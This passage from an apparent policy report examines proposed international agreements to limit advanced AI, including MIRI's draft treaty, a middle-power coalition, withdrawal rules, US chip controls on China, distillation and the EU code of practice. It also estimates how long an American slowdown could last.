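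The rules on public conditions and prompt termination cover attacks but not the sanctions that come before them. A government might therefore not know how to get sanctions lifted, even though it would know how to end a bombing. The American sanctions on India and Pakistan in 1998 had the same defect at first. Members could fix this gap in the agreement by applying both rules to every penalty.

### Who would decide

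In MIRI's draft, the United States and China form an Executive Council that makes all decisions by consensus. The council would review each attack afterward, but it could not rule against an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed. The same rule would let either country block a surprise inspection of its own territory.

The book's draft has a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected members. A majority can approve an inspection, so no country could block one alone. Outsiders would have more reason to trust this body, and by Drezner's argument, those with friendly countries on it would lose less by conceding. But the United States and China may not join an agreement that lets smaller countries outvote them on inspections of their own data centres, and without those two, the limits would not cover most of the leading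 developers.

The choice of council also affects how much say an outsider gets by joining. Under the two-country version, it could attend conferences and suggest amendments, but the United States and China could change the agreement without its vote. For example, they could lower the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ the year after it joined. An outsider would therefore worry, as Schelling described, that one concession will bring a demand for another. In the book's draft, every member has a vote at the yearly conference and any member can block changes to the main text, but the council can still change the training limits by majority vote.

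### An agreement that starts without the superpowers

Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens propose that middle powers put pressure on the superpowers together. A middle power cannot win the AI race and has little chance of stopping it alone. It could instead ally with a superpower and hope that the winner will still respect its independence.

The draft agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, signing would place little burden on a country and would show others that it was willing to take part. The European Union and India could together meet both thresholds, since the EU has nearly a fifth of world output and India has nearly a fifth of the world's people.

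Under one proposed agreement, members would limit exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. They would also agree on red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. A non-member that kept crossing them would face tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence before any attack. The agreement would borrow its system for inspections and training limits from a draft such as MIRI's.

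Stating the red lines in advance meets Schelling's condition that the target should know how much it has to do. It also offers some assurance, because an outsider that does not cross them avoids the heavier penalties. Members would impose each penalty at the same time, so that no country has to go first and a superpower's retaliation is spread among many.

The 20% threshold is low compared with the ozone treaty's requirement of two thirds of world consumption. It is also based on money and people but not chips. A coalition with the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, which supply lithography machines, memory and processors, would have far more power over American and Chinese developers than a larger coalition without them. Adding a threshold based on shares of the chip supply would fit the purpose better.

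The import restrictions would also hurt members more than the ozone treaty's did. Countries that refused to buy CFCs from outsiders could buy them from other members, and soon had substitutes. Most of the best AI services come from American and Chinese companies, so members would have to use weaker ones while firms in outside countries used the best. Members' own developers would gain customers, but the training limits would stop them from building equally capable models.

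Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, objects that Washington would not accept such pressure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats his critique as one strand of research on the subject. The nuclear cases support him. South Korea and Taiwan gave way because they depended on the United States. Many members of a middle-power coalition would also depend on it, but they would be making the demand rather than receiving it. Acting together would help them only if the United States had to retaliate against all of them equally, and it could instead threaten to withdraw troops from one country and offer another a tariff exemption.

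Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens expect the balance to change as the coalition grows. Each superpower could badly damage the others by joining, and the last one outside would be isolated from the rest of the world. If China joined, for example, the United States would face a far larger embargo and would no longer have a Chinese project to fear. The prediction is plausible if both governments mainly fear being overtaken. But if either mainly hopes to win, its rival's decision to stop would make racing more attractive, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

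The four authors recognise a version of this limit. Once a superpower believes that superintelligence is close, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and even complete isolation may not stop it. In the earlier inequality, *V* rises as the technology gets closer while the largest economic penalty stays about the same. Middle powers therefore need to act early, when fewer governments believe in the danger and it is harder to find enough of them to reach 20%.

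### How members might defect

Under MIRI's draft, a member that sold AI chips to an outsider without permission would be defecting, but one that declined to join in sanctions would not. MIRI explains that members need not enforce the ban on outsiders and must only "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by others. A small country could therefore stay in the agreement without risking its trade with a powerful neighbour outside it. But the members that did impose sanctions would bear all the cost, and outsiders could still trade with the rest, as Iran has continued to do with China despite sanctions.

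The middle-power agreement would require every member to impose the same penalties, so a member that held back would be breaking the agreement. The temptation to hold back would also grow at each stage. Canada might accept tighter export controls on AI software for American companies, but it sells most of its exports to the United States and could hardly survive a complete embargo. Its government would probably seek exemptions or leave before the final stage. American officials could predict this, so the threat of isolation might have little effect on them from the start.

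Members could also cheat by secretly keeping chips or doing banned research. An outsider's progress would make cheating more tempting, because each member would suspect the others of preparing for the agreement to fail. To detect cheating, MIRI's draft relies on national intelligence services, continuous monitoring of declared sites, and protection and asylum for whistleblowers. But Scher and colleagues concede that small groups working on new kinds of AI with ordinary computers would be hard to catch.

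Great powers may have little except reputation to enforce the rules between them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement signed by the NATO countries and China, and assumes that no member can switch off another's chips. In that case, the main consequence of a violation is that others will trust the violator less. A government that thinks an outsider is about to overtake it may consider this loss of trust minor.

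### Twelve months' notice or four

Most treaties let a member leave legally if it gives notice. The NPT requires three months' notice and the Chemical Weapons Convention 90 days, while the 1922 Washington treaty on warships required two years. MIRI's draft would require 12 months. Finke proposes four months, which is less than most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required.

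Finke's figure comes from an estimate of how fast an outsider could catch up. An outsider that had been far behind might get enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and start building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the limit by the time the data centre was ready.

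If the outsider begins building on 1 January, it could finish at the end of April and, after three months of training, have its new model at the end of July. A member that noticed the construction and gave notice on 1 February could start a larger training run on 1 June under Finke's rule. Under the 12-month rule, it would have to wait until the following February, six months after the outsider had its model.

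MIRI's draft would still make it very hard for a member to leave legally and race, whether its reason was a real threat from an outsider or an excuse. During the year of notice, the member must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other members may still attack it if it works towards superintelligence. These rules are meant to prevent a country from building up its industry as a member and then leaving with the results.

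The same rules might keep countries from joining. A government that joins can never leave with its chips, while one that stays outside keeps them but risks sanctions or attack. It is also unclear who would take the chips from the United States or China if either left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and cite North Korea as a country that left the NPT despite the consequences. Members could instead install switches that let each superpower disable the other's clusters, or put important data centres in other countries that could seize them. The draft does not require either measure.

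A four-month notice period for withdrawal would make joining less frightening, because members would know they could respond if an outsider caught up. But it would also make the agreement easier to destroy. If the United States gave notice because of a new data centre in an outside country, China would probably do the same within a week to avoid falling behind, and every limit could be gone within months. A mistaken intelligence report could set this off, and so could an outsider that began building only to get concessions, as Iran did with its centrifuges.

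Members would also have very little time to put pressure on the outsider. In 2006 the Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran nearly five months after demanding that it suspend enrichment. With four months' notice, members would need to have agreed on the penalties in advance, as in the middle-power proposal. Twelve months would leave time for sanctions and talks, but governments probably would not keep to the agreement that long while an outsider overtook them.

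Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Even then, a member might try to leave by arguing that circumstances had fundamentally changed, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows. That argument normally works only for changes the parties did not foresee, so it would be hard to make about an outsider if the agreement already had rules for outsiders.

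A less drastic response would be to raise the training limit temporarily for all members while they dealt with the outsider. Inspections would continue, and no member would have to leave the agreement. This would suit members that mainly fear being overtaken, but not MIRI, which expects superintelligence to be catastrophic whoever builds it.

### What outsiders would get for complying

MIRI's articles contain no rule like the ozone treaty's, which let members trade normally with a country that met the limits without joining. Even if an outsider stopped all large training runs, declared its chips and invited inspectors, members would still normally refuse to sell it more chips. The articles also include no procedure for applying to join, and no rule on whether a country could accept the training limits but reject, for example, the restrictions on research. Miotti's treaty is open to any state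 but has no terms for a country that wants to accept only some of the limits.

MIRI's coalition would immediately have to decide how to treat Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan's disputed status would make it hard for it to sign a treaty alongside China, and Article VI, read literally, could then require members to refuse it the machines its factories need. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear material under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

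Members could let any outsider buy chips on the same terms as a member if it registered all its large clusters, let inspectors monitor them and stayed below the training limit. Since inspectors would cover every large cluster, the outsider could not use imported chips to free its other chips for restricted training. India's uranium imports carried a similar risk, because they could free its domestic uranium for weapons. Members would still need to find any undeclared clusters, which is harder in a country that has not accepted surprise inspections.

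The drafts also offer countries few benefits for joining. Scher and colleagues present permission to keep and use AI chips as an incentive, but this mostly means being spared a penalty that members would otherwise impose. They also mention security and access to AI infrastructure, and a possible pool of resources for countries that give up the idea of a national AI programme, but no article promises any of these. Miotti's treaty commits members to work in good faith to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world, but it provides no money for this and no advantage for countries that join. Neither draft includes a fund like the one that helped bring China and India into the ozone treaty.

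An outsider that is behind would also want to know how long the limits would last. MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after years of success in AI safety research but leave the exact conditions open, and the United States and China would decide when members had met them. Finke proposes a first period of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A fixed period would help reassure a trailing country that joining would not keep it behind permanently. But Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the limits to expire could spend the last years preparing to race.

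## China as the outsider: chip controls and the effect of a one-sided slowdown

Any plan for limiting advanced AI must either include China as a founding member or treat it as the outsider that members most need to restrain. No such agreement exists yet, and the US government doesn't want limits. At November's summit of Pacific Rim economies (APEC) in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that might hold AI back, Interfax-Ukraine reported. But the United States has withheld advanced chips from China since 2022, which gives some evidence of how China responds to pressure. Several American companies say they want to slow down, but whether they can depends largely on how fast Chinese developers would catch up.

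### Four years of chip controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department issued its first broad controls on selling AI chips to China. It has changed the rules many times since.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | No sales of the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, or of machines for making advanced chips |
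| October 2023 | Ban extended to the A800 and H800, versions that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, added |
| April–July 2025 | Sales of the H20, a weaker chip, stopped and then allowed again |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Sales of the stronger H200 allowed, case by case |
| November 2026 | Chinese companies barred from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres |

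Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of the machines that chip factories need, adopted controls of their own in 2023.

Earlier rules governed where chips went, so a Chinese company could still rent them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The latest rule closes this large gap. Tseng, a reporter for *The Epoch Times*, dates it to 15 November and says it applies to companies headquartered in China and other "countries of concern". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

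### A shortage of chips and a push to make them at home

Chinese developers do not have enough chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Kyle Chan, in *China is scared of AI*, also describes Chinese companies as short of computing power. The chip controls explain only part of the shortage, because American companies also spend several times as much on data centres as Chinese companies do.

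Smuggling has reduced China's chip shortage but not ended it. Researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Even the higher estimates are well below the millions of chips American companies buy each year.

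China's own chips help less than its government would like. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that he expected Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025 but went back to Nvidia's for training after repeated failures. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which makes it hard for Chinese factories to produce better chips in large numbers. The controls on these machines may therefore hold China back more in the long run than the controls on chips.

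China's drive for chip independence began well before the American controls and grew after them. China set up a national chip fund in 2014 and the next year adopted a target of making most of its core components by 2025. A third round of the fund, in 2024, was about as large as the first two together. Chinese customers had preferred Nvidia's chips, but once Washington could cut those off at any time, they had a good reason to put up with Huawei's. The Chinese government must value independence very highly, because in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the scarce Nvidia chips they were still allowed to have, and it barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money.

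Chinese models have stayed competitive despite the shortage. Global Times (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in Arena ratings in March 2026. These ratings come from people who compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They are a poor measure of the gap, because two models can answer everyday questions about equally well and still differ greatly on long programming jobs. DeepSeek's prices are a clearer sign of strength. In September it charged $3.96 per million tokens (fragments of words) for text generated by its V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5.

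The chip controls have probably slowed the training of Chinese models while speeding up the growth of a Chinese chip industry. India's isolation from nuclear trade similarly held back its power programme but led it to learn to build reactors on its own. For now the slowdown in training looks like the larger effect, but it will shrink as China's chip industry grows. Members of a future agreement might then find that their best means of pressuring China is already much weaker.

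### Penalties that no restraint would lift

The chip controls deny China the best chips, but they have never come with any demand about the safety or speed of its AI work. China expects to go without those chips whether it slows down or not, so *a* and *b* in the earlier inequality are equal. Nobody has tried to make China limit AI in the past four years, so that period is not evidence that it refuses to do so under pressure.

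Washington has traded away parts of the controls, but not in return for limits on AI. Trump allowed sales of the H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Late in 2025 he and Xi Jinping made a one-year deal that partly rolled back both countries' trade and technology controls, as Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported. China suspended new restrictions on rare earths, metals used in magnets, cars and weapons, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* predicted another trade, of Chinese rare earths for American AI technology.

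Neither government's public account of the September and November summits mentions an offer of chips in return for limits on AI. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would keep restricting advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A secret offer is possible but unlikely, because the controls are also meant to keep the chips from China's army, and Washington could hardly ask for limits that it rejects for itself. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump in September as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

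Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten to throttle trade unless China accepts one that binds both countries. This would give China a way to avoid the penalty. But China can throttle trade too. Victor Gao of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, warned in November that China would tighten its rare-earth controls if Washington used a scandal at Nvidia to pressure it. Drezner's work also suggests that a rival will concede little under sanctions, particularly if it can hurt the country imposing them.

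In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. According to Global Times, an Energy Department notice of 27 October cited supply-chain and data-security risks. Neither reason concerns how DeepSeek trains its models, so training them more slowly would not win the business back. The company probably lost little, because Microsoft already offered DeepSeek's R1 model to cloud customers and anyone can download it.

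On 15 November the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. It comes from Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories will work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and against "economic coercion". They will also protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI depends on. Tseng reports that the text does not name China but refers to "hostile actors" who might gain a military or intelligence advantage.

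None of the terms that VOA and Tseng describe limits what the signatories may build, so the declaration is not a safety agreement that China could join or obey. It could make such an agreement easier to enforce later, because its signatories have promised to help enforce one another's rules on sensitive technology. The Netherlands, home of ASML, was expected to sign soon afterwards. Taiwan, despite its importance in chipmaking, was not among the first ten signatories.

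### How China sees it

Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning answered the next day. She called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said nobody should draw ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings" over it. Her colleague Lin Jian had made the same point in August, when he said China opposed forcing countries to take sides (Sajid, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*). *China's blueprint for global AI governance*, published in the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*, is harsher, accusing some countries of building "small yards with high fences" to hold back China and the developing world.

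Chinese state media read the American calls for a slowdown in the same way. In September a Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to curb Chinese AI and shut China out of global rule-making, according to Reuters' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. The charge has some basis, though the newspaper has its own reasons to make it. Amodei would keep the export controls while asking China to slow down, and would also stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He already supported the controls in early 2025, when he wrote after DeepSeek's successes that they had become "even more existentially important", in a passage quoted in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Anthropic's essay on two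 possible versions of 2028 argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not help the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, which gives Chinese officials another reason to doubt his motives. His wording is also unhelpful. In a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger" and suggests talking about what both sides stand to lose.

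Many people in Chinese AI also see no emergency. Chan reports that Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement too, but that they think loss of human control is a long way off because they have few chips and are progressing more slowly. If anything, they want to go faster to close the gap. Policymakers seem to agree that the danger is distant, and care more about securing supply chains and spreading AI through the economy. American chip controls may have contributed to this lack of concern, since people who work on smaller systems see fewer signs of danger.

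China does regulate AI. Most new models for the public must be registered with the government and pass tests before release. Other rules require labels on AI-generated material and restrict chatbots that behave like people. Chan says these rules mainly concern political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders, forbidden answers about Tiananmen Square and harm to children. But Chinese officials have also begun to worry about cyberattacks, especially since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. In September 2025, Chinese standards officials published a safety framework that lists loss of human control among the risks. China could add tests for more dangerous abilities to those it already requires before release.

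China has its own plan for international rules. Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to create it in Shanghai in July 2026. If the United States led a coalition to limit AI, governments that disliked the terms might turn to China instead for chips, models and a say in the rules.

### How far behind China is

Trump said in September that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Most careful estimates are lower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Since 2023 the gap has ranged from about four months to fourteen. In December 2026 ChinaTalk used the seven-month average to estimate how a slowdown by American companies would affect Chinese AI. It raised the figure to nine months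 because Epoch counts from public release, and American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The extra two months are one writer's judgement.

Chinese developers would be further behind without *fast-following*, all the ways a trailing developer gains from a leader's work. ChinaTalk calls it drafting, after cyclists who save effort by riding behind someone else. Distillation is the best-known method, but followers can also read published research, wait until training data becomes cheap, or steal.

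The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to measure how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories catch up. It estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on the past relation between computing power and capability, IFP calculates that this advantage should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the seven months that Epoch observes.

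The two estimates agree, but the one for distillation rests on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's own experiments with its R1 model, and depends heavily on the figure of 16. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, then effective computing power grows roughly thirteenfold each year. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, puts the American share of world AI computing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of five to one. By the same conversion, five times the computing power is worth about seven and a half months, and distillation would not be needed to explain the gap. National totals include many chips that the leading laboratories can't use, so IFP's ratio is probably the better one here. But the difference between the ratios shows what Beijing might gain by pooling the country's chips for a single project.

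The new rule on foreign data centres would have the opposite effect. If, to take an illustrative figure, Chinese laboratories rented a third of their computing power abroad, losing it would raise the ratio from 16 to 24 and set them back about another two months.

The evidence that distillation happens is better than the evidence of how much it helps. In February Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges with its models that it attributed to Chinese distillation campaigns. It attributed roughly 13 million of them to MiniMax, which concentrated on programming. ChinaTalk describes a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, reported in September. Chinese models are closest to American ones in programming, which is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research and for cyberattacks.

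### How long American companies could slow down

A simple formula gives a first estimate. Measure progress in months of work at the American companies' old pace, so that their speed before the slowdown is 1. Let *L* be their lead, *r* their speed after slowing down and *o* the outsider's speed. Each month the outsider closes the gap by *o* − *r*, so the lead lasts

*L* / (*o* − *r*) months

If American companies start nine months ahead and slow to half speed (*r* = 0.5) while Chinese companies continue at full speed (*o* = 1), the American lead lasts 18 months. But if American companies produce less to copy, Chinese companies should slow down too. If *o* falls to 0.75, the lead lasts 36 months.

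That drop would probably be gradual, because a developer has less to copy as it catches up. The last column below assumes that fast-following supplies a quarter of the outsider's speed at first, and that this contribution shrinks in proportion to the gap.

| American speed | Outsider keeps its speed | Outsider drops to 0.75 at once | Outsider drops gradually towards 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pause) | 9 months | 12 months | 10 months |
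| 0.5 | 18 months | 36 months | 25 months |
| 0.75 | 36 months | never catches up | never quite catches up |

In the first column, 18 months at half speed delays the American frontier by nine months, the same as a nine-month pause. If the outsider keeps its speed, members can't gain more delay than the lead they started with, however they spread it out. Any further delay requires the outsider to slow down too.

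Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety work. In the gradual case, going at half speed until China catches up gives about one extra year. Gaining two extra years would take a milder slowdown lasting about seven years, and nobody can expect such speeds to hold for that long. The result also depends heavily on the starting lead. At half speed against an outsider that doesn't slow down, a four-month lead lasts only eight months, and a 14-month lead lasts 28.

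ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate research, would take away much of American companies' lead but probably not all of it. Capability grows with multiples of computing power, so giving up half of that power shortens the lead by less than half. By IFP's conversion, halving computing power would reduce the American advantage from sixteenfold to eightfold, and the resulting lead from 13 months to just under 10.

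Alternatively, companies could keep building models but test them longer before release. Chinese developers would then wait longer for something to copy, and the true gap might even grow. But this would do nothing about accidents inside the laboratories, and several of the incidents that prompted calls for a slowdown involved unreleased models.

### Objections to the estimate

The least supported number in the calculation is *o*. IFP's 6.5 months is a gap, but the formula uses a rate of progress. Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers would slow down if American developers gave them less to follow, so the 0.75 is only an assumption. Chinese companies would also keep everything they had already learned.

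American companies may already be stopping much of the copying. Anthropic says early evidence shows that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says testers now recover its models' hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If these measures work, China will fall further behind whether or not anyone slows down, and a slowdown would prevent less copying. But resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign accounts. Customers can also see a programming model's actions even when its reasoning is hidden, so competitors can learn from those actions. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

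Another objection is that Chinese companies get more out of each chip, so a shortage matters less to them. ChinaTalk, following Anson Ho of Epoch, doubts this because developers with more chips can run more experiments. Useful Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies.

China might respond by speeding up, which is a harder problem. The formula assumes that *o* stays fixed or falls, but Beijing could see an American slowdown as a chance to take the lead within a few years. If it wants that lead, it has good reason to pool chips, spend more and relax its rules, and *o* could rise above 1. At *o* = 1.25, a nine-month American lead lasts only 12 months if the US moves at half speed. Nvidia, with fewer orders at home, would also have a stronger motive to lobby for sales to China.

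Assuming steady speeds is also unrealistic if AI begins to do most AI research. A developer that automated its research could make months of progress in weeks. American companies that had agreed not to automate theirs would have almost no warning, and their lead could disappear before they could speed up again. A one-sided slowdown would therefore need a condition for ending it, such as signs that a Chinese developer had reached a certain level of automation, and intelligence good enough to detect when that condition was met.

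### Why chips and talks belong together

The lead that would let American companies slow down comes largely from their advantage in chips, and the controls help preserve that advantage. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead to gain time for managing risks and leverage in negotiations. But The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames the controls on a belief that whoever first builds AI as capable as people wins everything, and argues that such a contest leaves many losers and no winners.

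The United States can use its chip controls as leverage only if it is willing to relax them. When *o* equals *r*, the formula gives no date for catching up, however small the lead, so if both countries kept to the same speed, the United States could sell China some chips and still stay ahead. Trading chips for limits could therefore protect the lead better than the controls alone. But if China cheated, it would have more chips than before. Permission to rent computing power abroad would be the safest thing to offer first, because Washington could quickly withdraw it. However, Washington has just removed that permission with the November 2026 rule, without asking for anything in return.

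The US and Chinese governments are discussing AI, though on narrower matters than a slowdown. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* recalls a first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and a joint statement that November that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged them to discuss slowing down as well. China's commerce ministry says the first AI dialogue has since taken place as part of the countries' regular trade consultations.

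Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides would work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. In mid-November the incident channel was not yet working, and warnings depended on senior officials contacting each other directly, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips remained.

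The understanding on military decisions is closest to a narrow ban, the easiest level on Amodei's scale of possible agreements, although neither side has published a text or a way to verify it. Sharing test methods could lead to his next level, testing before release. China may be readier for that than the United States because it already requires companies to submit their models. It would be harder to persuade each government to let the other see test results that reveal what its own models can do.

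China might not share Amodei's view that a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is among the hardest terms to agree on. If the limit applied only above a high level of capability, it would bind American companies first, and Chinese companies could continue at full speed until they reached that level. China would give up little by accepting such a limit, and would have no reason to complain of being frozen in second place. The United States would give up part of its lead in return for a promise that China would have to keep only later, when it had nearly caught up and had the most to gain by breaking it.

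## Pressure on companies that do not sign or slow down

A government can regulate a company without its consent, whereas limits on Chinese AI need the Chinese government's consent. It can set conditions that companies must meet to sell in its market. Rival companies lack this authority, but they can adopt a safety practice and hope that other companies' staff and customers start asking for it. They can also slow down first, or offer to slow down if the others do.

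### The European code that Meta refused

The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025. Developers must document these models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, secure the models and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

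In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice explaining how to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, along with about twenty other companies. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

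Refusing the code does not exempt a company from the AI Act. The main difference is in how it proves that it complies.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the act | The same | The same |
| Proof of compliance | Following the code | Its own methods, which the Commission expects it to compare with the code |
| Supervision | Focuses on whether the company keeps to the code | May include more requests for information and for access to models |
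| Fines | The Commission takes promises under the code into account | No such promises to count |

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

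It is not yet clear whether the Commission treats Meta or xAI more strictly than the companies that signed everything. The Commission does not have to publish its requests for information, and an investigation that ends in a fine would normally take much longer than four months. For now, the main advantage of signing is an expectation of less paperwork, which Meta evidently valued less than its freedom to interpret the act for itself.

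A company can also keep its product out of Europe. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. When Meta first withheld such models in 2024, it blamed unpredictable European regulation, but it still trained them. If members of a future agreement relied on market access to limit training, they would need a market too valuable for developers to leave.

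xAI signed part of the code because companies could sign one chapter without the others. It rejected the copyright rules but accepted those on severe risks, which matter most for an agreement on advanced AI. If the Commission had required companies to sign the whole code, xAI might not have signed any of it.

### Promises in Seoul and the theory that rivals copy

Sixteen companies made an earlier set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a policy stating which risks from its models it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among them. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. DeepSeek did not join, but in December 2024 it and 16 other Chinese companies signed similar commitments written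 by a Chinese industry group. A company outside an agreement may therefore accept a practice more readily when a group from its own country proposes it.

The policies were due by February 2025. Later that year METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models, counted only twelve companies that had published one. xAI had a draft in February and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicised the delay. xAI's final version appeared in August, about three weeks after the company signed the EU's safety chapter, which requires such a policy. The EU commitment may have influenced xAI more than the embarrassment did, although the timing could be a coincidence.

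Amodei thinks companies copy each other's visible safety practices even when no law requires it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In his second essay on pacing, he writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

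Some evidence supports this theory. Anthropic published the first Seoul-type policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own within nine months. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, including a badge and a company laptop. Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times. Even the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), a severe critic, accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

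But a company attracts the best staff partly by having the best models. Amodei concedes that his method works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices. He considers this a bad trade, because he thinks even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what is needed.

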